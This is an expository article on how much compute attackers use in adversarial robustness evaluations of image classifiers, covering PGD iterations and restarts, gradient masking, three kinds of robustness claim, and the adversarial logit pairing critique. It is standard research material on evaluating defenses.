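# Attacker compute in adversarial robustness claims: iterations, restarts and attack ensembles

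## Adversarial examples, PGD and what an attack costs

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary photographs, but someone who changes the pixels slightly, often by less than a person would notice, can usually make an undefended network return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which change a network's training, architecture or preprocessing to try to keep its labels stable. They normally test a defense by attacking it themselves and reporting the share of test images on which the attack failed. A defense that holds against ten steps of a standard attack may fail against a thousand steps, or against the same ten steps repeated from many starting points. It is not obvious that such a failure refutes the original claim.

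### The attacker's problem

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into an error. The working definition for images is narrower. Given an image *x* with correct label *y*, another image *x′* is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of *x* and the model gives it a label other than *y*. The limit ε is the perturbation bound, and it must be stated with the norm used to measure the distance.

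The L-infinity norm measures only the largest single change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A bound of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A common L2 bound is 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that much of this field uses for testing. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 values. An attacker with an L2 bound of 0.5 could change a single value by half its range or change every value by about 2.3 levels. A change of 8 levels to every value has an L2 length of about 1.74. The two bounds therefore permit different sets of images,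 and robustness under one does not establish robustness under the other.

The perturbation bound is one part of a threat model, which states what kind of attacker a defense is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Papers usually assume the attacker has white-box access, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as full access to the network's architecture and weights and to the defense. If the defense makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes. This assumption follows the principle in computer security that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Most papers specify little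 about the attacker's capabilities beyond the perturbation bound. Authors could also state a limit on the attacker's compute, but they usually don't.

### Projected gradient descent

Inside the bound, the attacker looks for the change that hurts most. "Hurts" needs a number, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With θ for the model's weights and δ for the change to the image, the problem is

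$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the inner maximisation, because their training method wraps a second optimisation around it. Their tool for solving it was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in the L-infinity case repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

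The gradient ∇ gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so each value moves up or down by the same amount α, the step size. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. The procedure is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. In the L2 version, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change if necessary to fit the bound.

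For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8 levels, a step size of 2 levels and seven iterations. With this bound, a colour value that starts at 100 in the original image must stay between 92 and 108. If an update moves it from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108. Seven steps of 2 cover at most 14 levels, so a value that starts at one edge of the 16-level range cannot quite reach the other. The step size has to suit the number of iterations, because very small steps barely change the values in a short run, and very large ones make them jump from edge to edge.

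PGD commonly starts from a random point within the bound rather than from the original image. A restart runs the same attack again from another random point. PGD-*n*×*r* means *n* iterations from each of *r* random starting points, and the attack succeeds on an image if any of the *r* runs succeeds. PGD-*n* means a single start. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step from the original image.

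PGD climbs toward a local maximum of the loss, and which one it approaches depends on where it starts. The loss has many local maxima because a network stacks many layers of nonlinear units, and different units switch on and off as the image changes. If the loss were a concave function of the pixels, a run with suitable steps would approach the highest value from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima scattered through the permitted region, with very similar loss values. They took this similarity as a sign that PGD solves the problem well in practice, though they conceded that isolated and much higher maxima might exist. There is also no practical general method for finding the true optimum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that the closely related problem of finding the smallest adversarial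 change is NP-hard, and that exact methods take too much computation for large, normally trained networks.

A finite run of PGD can fail on an image for which an adversarial example exists. Running the altered image through the model once confirms a success, but a failure may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that this run did not find one. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack, is therefore always at least as high as worst-case accuracy, the share for which no permitted change causes an error. The same published percentage can accompany the claim that no adversarial example exists, the weaker claim that no attacker with a stated amount of compute finds one, or the still weaker claim that one attack failed.

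A defense may also make the gradients PGD relies on useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that such defenses only exploit weaknesses in some attacks. Gradient masking can arise from a very rough loss surface, such as the "spiky" one plotted in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), or from numerical rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum in which the term for the correct class has the factor *p* − 1, where *p* is the model's probability for that class, and each other term has the probability of its own class as a factor. When the model is so confident that the computer rounds *p* to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, the whole gradient is zero and PGD does not move, however many steps it runs. Multiplying all of a network's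 output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein reversed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defense. Under standard PGD, the model had a measured robust accuracy of 90.2% at ε = 8/255. After they divided the output scores by a million, the same attack reduced it to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%.

### From the training loop to the test

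PGD is popular in large part because of adversarial training, the defense that Mądry and colleagues built on it. For each batch of training images, the trainer first runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images instead of the originals. Formally, the trainer chooses θ to minimise the average of the inner maximum. The attack has to be short because it runs for every image in every pass through the data. With seven PGD steps per image, each weight update needs seven extra forward and backward passes, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Mądry and colleagues also saw no point in restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start in each pass.

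For their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Madry and colleagues kept the same settings and raised the number of steps from 7 to 20. Accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. They stopped there because other settings brought no significant further drop, and their plots showed the loss levelling off after a few iterations. This was a reasonable place to stop for that model, but the same settings may not be enough for a network trained or built differently. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the defense may be overfitted to it. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, likewise concluded that evaluation against PGD at default settings can mislead.

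Short runs remained in use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses PGD-20 with three restarts for its robustness figures and justifies the 20 steps as a balance between tractability and depth. *MemLoss* (2025) includes an additional PGD test with 40 steps and five restarts, a protocol taken from earlier work. Researchers presumably keep short runs partly out of habit and for comparability with older results, but they also do so to save compute, especially when they have many models to test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, cite Battle of the Backbones, a 2023 comparison of pretrained vision models that used 20-step PGD, and Robust CLIP, a 2024 project that attacked only 1,000 samples per dataset. In their own tests of 42 pretrained networks, ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct classifications under a 10-step attack and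 8.4% under a 200-step attack, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points under the same change.

### Counting the cost

An attack's compute is the number of forward and backward passes through the model per input, unless another unit is named. A forward pass computes the model's output for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each PGD iteration uses one of each, which together count as one gradient step. PGD-*n*×*r* therefore takes *n* × *r* gradient steps, or twice that many passes.

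Papers most often report iterations, which work well enough for comparing PGD runs but poorly for comparing different attacks. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein designed to find the smallest adversarial change, makes two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so they allowed PGD one and a half times as many iterations to compensate. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in *AttackBench*. Because some of these run restarts or a search for good settings inside a single "iteration", they wrapped each model in a counter that logs every forward and backward pass and stops the attack when it exceeds its limit.

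Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes as queries. In work on black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs, a query is only a forward pass. The black-box component of AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks, makes up to 5,000 such queries per image and computes no gradients, so 5,000 of its queries don't take the same amount of compute as 5,000 PGD steps.

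Passes are also a poor unit for comparing models, since one pass through a large network can take a hundred times the arithmetic of one pass through a small network. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) corrects for that. Wall-clock time measures how long the evaluator waits, but it varies with the hardware, the code and the number of perturbation bounds tested. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 restarts each, Croce and Hein's PGD runs took 31,900 seconds and their FAB runs 12,093. PGD needed a separate run for each of five bounds, at about 6,400 seconds apiece, whereas one FAB run covers every bound. PGD was therefore nearly twice as fast as FAB for a single bound, but took more than two and a half times as long for all five.

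The spread between light and heavy PGD settings is far larger than any of these discrepancies:

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Passes per image | Gradient steps for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 20 | 100,000 |
| PGD-1000×10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100 million |
| PGD-200×10,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 20 billion |

Adversarial training with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 35 million attack steps over 100 passes through the data. PGD-1000×10 on the test set takes nearly three times as many, and PGD-200×10,000 more than 500 times as many. The table gives maximum step counts, because an evaluator can drop an image as soon as one run succeeds on it, so a weak model takes fewer steps to break. Images that survive require every step, so if half the test set withstands the whole attack, the evaluator must run at least half the maximum.

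Huang and colleagues' timings give a rough conversion from gradient steps to GPU-hours. They attacked 42 networks on 994 images, with five restarts at each of two step sizes, or 100 gradient steps per image in the 10-step setting and 2,000 in the 200-step setting. The recorded time rose from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, about 19 times as long for 20 times the steps. If every image went through the full attack, the heavier setting took about 83 million gradient steps, or about two million per GPU-hour. At that rate, attacking 10,000 images on one GPU would take about three minutes with PGD-10, 49 hours with PGD-1000×10, and 9,800 hours, or more than a year, with PGD-200×10,000. A small CIFAR-10 network would run faster and a very large model slower, so these figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

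## What a robustness claim covers, and why compute is usually left out

Suppose a paper reports that a defended classifier labels 50% of test images correctly under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. Someone else runs PGD-1000 within the same bound, and accuracy falls to 42%. The results conflict only if the paper claimed more than the result of its own test. A "robust accuracy" of 50% can mean accuracy against any perturbation within the bound, against attackers with limited compute, or against one attack at one setting, and authors often don't specify which they mean.

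### Three claims and their order

Let *f* be the classifier and *B*(*x*) the set of all images within distance ε of *x*. An attack *a* takes an image and its label and returns some image *a*(*x*, *y*) from *B*(*x*). Three accuracies follow, each a probability over test images and over any random choices the attack makes:

$$W=\Pr\left[f(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x'\in B(x)\right]$$

$$M(a)=\Pr\left[f(a(x,y))=y\right]$$

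$$C_T=\inf_{\mathrm{cost}(a)\le T} M(a)$$

A worst-case claim gives a lower bound on *W*, the model's worst-case accuracy. A compute-bounded claim gives a lower bound on *C<sub>T</sub>*, the lowest accuracy to which any attack using at most *T* compute can reduce the model. An attack-relative claim reports *M*(*a*), the robust accuracy measured under one named attack *a*.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, defines robust accuracy as *W*. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal model for *C<sub>T</sub>*. It defines risk as the highest success probability of any attacker in a chosen class. It narrows the class first to attackers who respect the perturbation bound, and then to those whose program, written as a circuit of logic gates, has at most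 a given size.

The three accuracies have a fixed order:

$$W\le C_T\le M(a)\quad\text{whenever } \mathrm{cost}(a)\le T.$$

If every image in *B*(*x*) gets the right label, every attack on *x* fails, so no attack can push accuracy below *W*. *C<sub>T</sub>* is the lowest accuracy that attacks within the budget *T* can reach, so no single attack within that budget can give a lower one. Raising *T* admits more attacks, so *C<sub>T</sub>* can only fall or stay the same. An attack that needs more compute than *T* can give an accuracy above, below or equal to *C<sub>T</sub>*, but not below *W*.

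In the example, PGD-1000 shows that *W* is at most 42%, so a worst-case claim of 50% is false. The attack-relative claim is still true because the model still classifies 50% of inputs correctly under PGD-20. Only a rerun of PGD-20 with a different outcome could refute that claim.

Whether PGD-1000 refutes a compute-bounded claim depends on the claim's budget, *T*. PGD-1000 takes 1,000 gradient steps, or 2,000 passes, so it refutes a claim of 50% for any budget of 2,000 passes or more. It refutes a claim limited to 40 passes, the number PGD-20 uses, only if enough of its successes came within the first 20 steps, because stopping the run at step 20 then gives a successful 40-pass attack.

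PGD-20's failure is still poor evidence for the 40-pass claim, because that claim covers every method an attacker could use with 40 passes. For example, the CIFAR-10 defense whose gradients rounded to zero lost most of its measured accuracy when Croce and Hein rescaled its output scores, with no extra steps. So an author who replaces a worst-case claim with a compute-bounded one is still making a claim that the published test doesn't establish.

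A compute-bounded claim also depends on which of the attacker's work is counted. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) discusses the corresponding problem for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. Two messages with the same output always exist, so there is always a very fast program that outputs such a pair because the pair is written into its code, though people may be unable to write that program down. Similarly, for a fixed model and a fixed test set, some program holds a list of adversarial examples and returns them without any passes. If *T* counted only passes, *C<sub>T</sub>* would equal *W* for every budget. Garg and colleagues avoid this by drawing the test image after the model is trained and by counting the size of the attacker's program, so that a long list counts against the attacker's limit. Anyone who states a compute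 limit for a real classifier should likewise specify whether it includes the work the attacker does before seeing the image.

### What the stated threat model rules out

Carlini and colleagues say that anyone attacking a published defense should keep to its stated threat model. If the claim is robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, someone who finds adversarial examples with an L-infinity distance below 0.1 has learned something useful but has not broken the defense. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity change of 0.1 can have an L2 length of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit of 1.5.

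Their reason is that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. They argue that without a stated threat model, a robustness claim is often either trivial or impossible to refute. Refutation is trivial if the attacker may do anything, such as replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and impossible if the claim's authors can answer each successful attack by adding a limit they had not mentioned before.

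Athalye and colleagues followed this practice in a study of nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The defense papers argued for white-box robustness but offered no proof. Athalye and colleagues stayed within the perturbation bound that each paper claimed, which was 0.031 in the L-infinity norm for most of them. They noted that imperceptible adversarial examples are often easy to find outside a stated bound. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. Six defenses failed completely and one failed partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not push their accuracy below what the papers claimed.

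Athalye and colleagues required attacks to stay within the perturbation bound but did not limit the number of iterations. Their example of a complete claim also sets no limit on compute: 90% accuracy within an L-infinity distance of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. In a conference talk on the paper, they gave a similar example of a good threat model, which specified an L2 distance below 5 and white-box knowledge but again no compute limit.

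Most defense papers don't state such a limit either, so readers have to decide how to interpret its absence. A table entry for "PGD-20" describes the test and does not by itself imply a limit on the attacker, because Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report every attack with its settings, including the number of iterations, whether or not the attacker is supposed to have a budget. The entry is an attack-relative claim, and taken literally it is true. When the same authors write that their model "is robust at ε = 8/255 to white-box attackers", they limit only the size of the change, so the natural reading is the worst-case one. There is little support for a compute-bounded reading of either claim, because the authors never gave a value for *T*.

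If authors do state a resource limit, the rule requires attackers to respect it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) gives an example from outside image classification. The defense alters a language model's answers so that a rival who trains a "student" model on them gets a worse student. Its original evaluation gave the attacker 5,231 queries. The attack in the 2026 paper kept to that number and recovered much of the lost student accuracy by deleting repetitions from the collected answers. The limit covered only the number of queries, so the paper also tested an attacker that used them differently, asking some prompts again after a wrong answer instead of asking every prompt exactly once.

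Many of the compute budgets in this literature limit the evaluator, not the attacker. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that evaluators usually settle for an upper bound on accuracy, and that a tighter bound usually takes an attack that uses more compute. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives a method for choosing a set of attacks within the evaluator's budget of forward and backward passes. An evaluator stops when such a budget runs out, but that is no reason to expect an attacker to stop at the same point.

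### The case for leaving compute open

One argument for leaving compute out starts from the definition of *W*. A perturbation bound defines a set of images, and a model either labels all of them correctly or doesn't, regardless of who searches the set or for how long. An attack is only a way to measure this, and a longer attack measures it more accurately. Croce and colleagues accordingly define their threat model by white-box access and the set of allowed perturbations. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) also separates the allowed perturbations from the way the attack searches them. Its threat model limits the change to each colour value and the average change over the whole image, while a separate component guides the attack toward some permitted changes over others.

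One objection is that other definitions are possible. Compute is a capability in the ordinary sense, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort to the capabilities that a threat model should cover. Adversarial examples can also exist where efficient attackers rarely find them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Garg and colleagues constructed a classifier that efficient attackers almost never fool, although an attacker with unlimited compute would fool it about half the time.

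An author can claim robustness to bounded search, but would have to state the bound. The definition determines what a claim means if it gives only a norm and an ε, but it doesn't follow that *W* is always the quantity worth knowing.

White-box access gives a more practical reason to leave compute out. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the attack on their own hardware and submit only the finished image. A company can limit queries to its own service, but it can't count passes through someone else's copy of the model, so it has no way to hold the attacker to 20 steps.

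Attackers do face practical limits, since they have to pay for hardware and some have deadlines. White-box access is also often a cautious assumption about deployed systems whose weights are secret. Where attackers can only send queries, a query limit is natural and enforceable. This supports stating a black-box threat model with a query limit, but it does little to justify a threat model in which the attacker has the weights and can use them only 20 times, because almost no attacker is in that position.

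Carlini (2018) wrote in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that "no reasonable threat model" lets an attacker run 10 or 100 steps but not 1,000. He later marked that page as out of date and referred readers to the 2019 paper he wrote with others. In that paper, Carlini and colleagues make the weaker claim that there are "few reasonable threat models" in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. They don't describe the exceptions or explain the change, but the later wording leaves room for a defender to argue that their case is one of the few.

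For ordinary image classifiers, the premise is easy to accept. At the earlier rough rate of two million gradient steps per GPU-hour, attacking one image takes about 0.2 seconds of GPU time with 100 steps and about 2 seconds with 1,000. An attacker may need only one image, but an evaluator who tests 10,000 needs about half an hour for the shorter attack and five hours for the longer one, so the pressure to keep attacks short falls mainly on evaluators. Athalye and colleagues make the same point. If two defenses are equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other, they do not count the slower one as more robust.

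The argument for going from 100 iterations to 1,000 holds only while the total compute is trivial, so it doesn't justify unlimited compute. Someone could repeat it to go from 1,000 to 10,000, since few attackers can run the first but not the second, but after enough repetitions the compute is no longer trivial. PGD-200×10,000 takes about a GPU-hour per image, which is little for a single valuable target and a lot for someone who wants to alter a million images.

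*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defenses for language models, goes further and asks whether a defense works at all rather than how hard it is to break. It doesn't accept that needing a day on a GPU cluster to break a defense is security comparable to cryptographic hardness. That standard for "secure" is defensible, but it rests on more than the observation that 1,000 steps take little compute.

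Carlini and colleagues add a second premise to the iterations argument, that a threat model must not constrain the approach an attacker takes. Carlini defends this premise more fully on his page, arguing that for any fixed attack, a defender can find changes that make it fail without making the system safer. He compares this to encrypting a message by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Once people know to move the letters back by 13, the designer switches to 14, which defeats the old attack but leaves the cipher just as weak.

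Athalye and colleagues found something similar in thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros before it enters the network. Combined with adversarial training, the defense reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its authors' own attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result, then used an attack suited to the encoding to reduce the accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

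This is a strong argument against treating attack-relative claims as evidence of robustness, but by itself it doesn't weaken compute-bounded claims. Moving the letters back by 14 places takes no more work than moving them by 13, and a compute-bounded claim already covers any method within the compute limit. However, adapting an attack often increases the compute it needs. To attack through a component without a usable gradient, such as thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations to compensate. Against a defense that randomly switches off units in the network, they summed ten gradients at every step. A compute limit that looks generous for standard PGD may therefore exclude the attacks needed to test a particular defense.

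Attacks also improve after publication, which can overturn an estimate of what is computationally feasible. Athalye and colleagues hold that a strong defense must withstand both existing and future attacks within its threat model. One of the ICLR defenses resized and padded each image at random before classification. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% without going through all the patterns, by drawing random samples at each step to estimate the average gradient.

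A compute-bounded claim also covers future methods, since *C<sub>T</sub>* ranges over all attacks within the budget, including those that nobody has invented yet. Only cheaper hardware can then make the claim outdated, and the defender could allow for that with a margin. But the evidence for the claim is weak, because nobody can run every attack that fits into 2,000 passes, and the history of these defenses gives little reason to trust that the known attacks come close to the best. A worst-case claim that rests only on failed attacks has the same problem, so the possibility of better attacks is a reason to be less confident in both kinds of claim, not a specific objection to bounding compute.

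The remaining argument is that researchers use robust accuracy to rank defenses, which requires the figures to estimate the same quantity. Carlini warns against comparing a new defense's 90% under old, fixed attacks with an older defense's 10% under attacks designed for it. If every figure is an upper bound on *W*, researchers should keep the lowest. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule without exceptions. If later work reduces a defense from 99% to 80%, they say other papers should cite 80%, because the original result is wrong. The leaderboard by Croce and colleagues lists the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure that any evaluation has produced. In the 2021 version, the top CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% under the standard attack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack. Replacing the first figure with the second makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity.

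With a common budget, figures would also be comparable in the sense that everyone would report accuracy after the same number of passes, but the same budget can bring an attack close to *W* on one model and leave it far away on another. Going from 10 to 200 steps lowered the accuracy of one of the pretrained networks mentioned earlier by more than 50 percentage points and that of another by only 2. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and its risk under a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack, which in terms of accuracy is *M*(*a*) − *W*. A weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing on more images doesn't reduce this error as it does ordinary sampling error, which can go in either direction.

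Uesato and colleagues found that PixelDefend, a defense that uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, had 75% accuracy under the original type of attack but less than 10% under theirs. For an adversarially trained network with 47% accuracy under PGD, their attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Ranking models at a fixed attack budget would mix robustness with resistance to one search procedure and would favour models like PixelDefend.

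Researchers could instead publish how attack success changes with compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does this for language models. It plots the share of successful attacks against the average number of floating-point operations spent per prompt, and reports how much compute an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. If no tested budget reaches that rate, it reports the required compute as infinite. Such a curve gives more information than a single accuracy figure, and readers can pick the budget that fits their situation. But the curve describes only one attack, so a better attack would shift it, and an infinite value means only that this attack did not reach the given success rate within the tested budgets.

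### Which purposes need an unbounded attacker

Carlini and colleagues list three common motives for studying robustness: defending against real attackers, testing a model's worst-case reliability, and measuring progress toward human abilities. They say all three require estimating a defense's maximum vulnerability, so evaluators should always assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to develop the optimal attack. As worded, this assumption covers only development time, and an attack that takes a year to develop could run in 20 steps. If it is also meant to cover unlimited compute at run time, the three motives support it to different degrees.

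A security motive supports the arguments about offline access, how little compute an iteration takes, and future attacks, because they all concern what attackers can do. It gives much less support to the argument from the definition of *W*, because an adversarial example that no attacker can ever find does no harm. Carlini and colleagues themselves ask that a defense with a security purpose have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary, and real adversaries have budgets. A compute limit therefore makes the most sense when the motive is security, provided the authors can say who has that budget and why (the economics come later). It is hard to name any such attacker for a 20-step limit, so the security motive doesn't help justify one.

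When the goal is reliability, the attacker is only a way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. If even a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, random events are very unlikely to do so. A stronger attacker is always better for this inference, so there is no reason to limit the search to a realistic amount of compute.

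If PGD-1000 succeeds after PGD-20 fails, we know an adversarial example exists, but we learn little about how often ordinary noise would produce one. The misclassified images could fill so little of the permitted region that random changes almost never land on them. An engineer who cares about accidents can take the failure of a long attack as reassurance, but would need a separate estimate of frequency before treating its success as a practical danger.

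The comparison with humans fits the worst-case reading best. Croce and colleagues rely on perturbation bounds that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted region. A person should therefore classify any image in that region correctly, and the question is whether the model does too, regardless of how long someone searched for an exception. Human robustness is partly an assumption, because nobody can run gradient descent on a person, and Carlini and colleagues mention evidence that people who see an image only briefly are also vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

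## More iterations and the test of convergence

The simplest way to use more compute in an attack is to run it for longer. Extra iterations help only if the shorter run stopped before PGD had found the best adversarial example it could reach from that starting point. This can happen because the steps did not cover enough distance, or because the gradients of the loss surface pointed in poor directions.

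### Why a short run fails

In L-infinity PGD, each step moves a colour value by α, so *n* steps move it by at most *n*α. The permitted region is 2ε wide. A value that starts at one edge can reach the other only if

$$n \ge \frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

A value that starts at the original image, in the middle of the region, needs half as many steps to reach an edge.

With ε = 16/255 and α = 2/255, crossing the whole region takes 16 steps, and reaching an edge from the middle takes 8. If the evaluator stops after 10 steps, a value that starts in the middle can take only one step in the wrong direction and still reach the correct edge, which is then nine steps away. With a random start, on average three in eight values start more than 20 levels from the edge they need, which is too far to cover in 10 steps. The attack may still succeed, since an adversarial example doesn't have to lie at the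 edge, but it can't reach much of the region.

The formula gives a minimum, and attacks usually need more steps because the gradient changes direction as the image changes. Carlini and colleagues say the number of iterations needed is generally proportional to the allowed distortion and inversely proportional to the step size. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), they expect white-box attacks with steps of one level to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, although 16 such steps are enough to cross the region.

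The shape of the loss surface explains much of the difference. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't shorten its steps unless the computer rounds it to zero. But where the surface is nearly flat, small local irregularities can determine the sign, and the steps may not lead toward adversarial examples. On a bumpy surface, the sign changes from one point to the next, and successive steps partly cancel. In both cases, a longer run may eventually leave the flat or bumpy region.

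PGD can also get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the loss is highest between two positions that a pixel value can reach with its fixed step size. The value steps past the peak, the gradient changes sign, and the next step takes it back. If every value either alternates like this or stays at a limit of its allowed range, the attack keeps returning to the same images, and running it for more steps can't help.

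### Adversarial logit pairing

A well-documented example of a defense that failed against a longer attack comes from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They wanted to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier defenses had almost no accuracy against multi-step white-box attacks. Their method trains on a mixture of original and adversarial images and adds a penalty when the network's logits, its raw output scores, differ between the two versions of an image. For a batch of *m* images, it minimises

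$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde{x}_i)\right),$$

where *J* is the ordinary adversarial training loss, *f* gives the logits, *x̃<sub>i</sub>* is the adversarial version of *x<sub>i</sub>*, *D* measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues hoped that this would lead the network to rely on meaningful features of the image. The paper also proposed clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two cheaper methods whose weaknesses have more to do with random restarts.

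They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for an Inception v3 network under targeted white-box attack at ε = 16/255. Adversarial training without the pairing penalty reached 3.9%, and ordinary training reached 0.7%. A ResNet-101 network reached 30.2% with pairing. Each figure was the lowest accuracy under any of eight attacks. Some of these were one-step attacks, and the multi-step attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. As in the worked example above, even the longest attack could move a value by at most 20 levels in a region 32 levels wide.

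Compute is not a convincing reason for stopping there. Training took about six days on 50 GPUs, or roughly 7,200 GPU-hours. At the rough rate given earlier, two million gradient steps per GPU-hour, running 1,000 steps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 25 GPU-hours. Even if the hardware was ten times slower than that, the test would have taken less than 4% of the training compute.

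In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. They reported that increasing this to 100 steps "significantly degrades accuracy", but gave no figure for that run. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. At the same ε of 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attack, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label on 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

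They also plotted the loss around individual test images, with the sign of the gradient as one axis and a random pattern of plus and minus signs as the other. Near some images, the defended model's loss was lower and bumpier than an undefended model's. Plots of the loss at each PGD step showed that the attack took longer on the defended model but still succeeded. At ε = 16/255, both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy, so logit pairing had slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples.

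Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said their published numbers came from different, unreleased models, which they were still investigating at the time of the critique. Engstrom and colleagues also compared their result on a residual network with the 27.9% for Inception v3. The attack therefore did not strictly refute the published figure. Carlini and colleagues later recommended that authors release the exact model they evaluated, which would have settled the matter here.

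A worst-case accuracy claim of 27.9% is false for the released model, because the untargeted attack shows that its worst-case accuracy is at most 0.1%. The evidence against the unreleased models is indirect, but it leaves a worst-case claim about them unsupported. The only public ImageNet models trained with this defense had almost no robustness, and the original attacks were too short to show that the unreleased models were different.

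The critique doesn't refute the attack-relative claim, because it doesn't show that Kannan and colleagues' own attacks would have given a different result on their own models. They were also fairly careful about what that result meant, writing that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to the measured robustness and that someone might develop a successful attack later. However, they presented the method as the state-of-the-art defense against white-box attacks, and their threat model limited the size of the change to the input and the attacker's knowledge but not compute. Readers therefore had good reason to think the claim covered attacks with more than ten steps.

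A compute-bounded claim of 27.9% would fail for the released model at a budget of 2,000 passes, enough for 1,000 gradient steps. At 200 passes, it would be in serious doubt because of the result with 100 steps. Neither paper shows whether it would hold at 20 passes, the budget of the original ten-step attacks. Ten steps of 4/255 would use the same compute and could cross the whole region, but none of the original multi-step attacks used steps that large.

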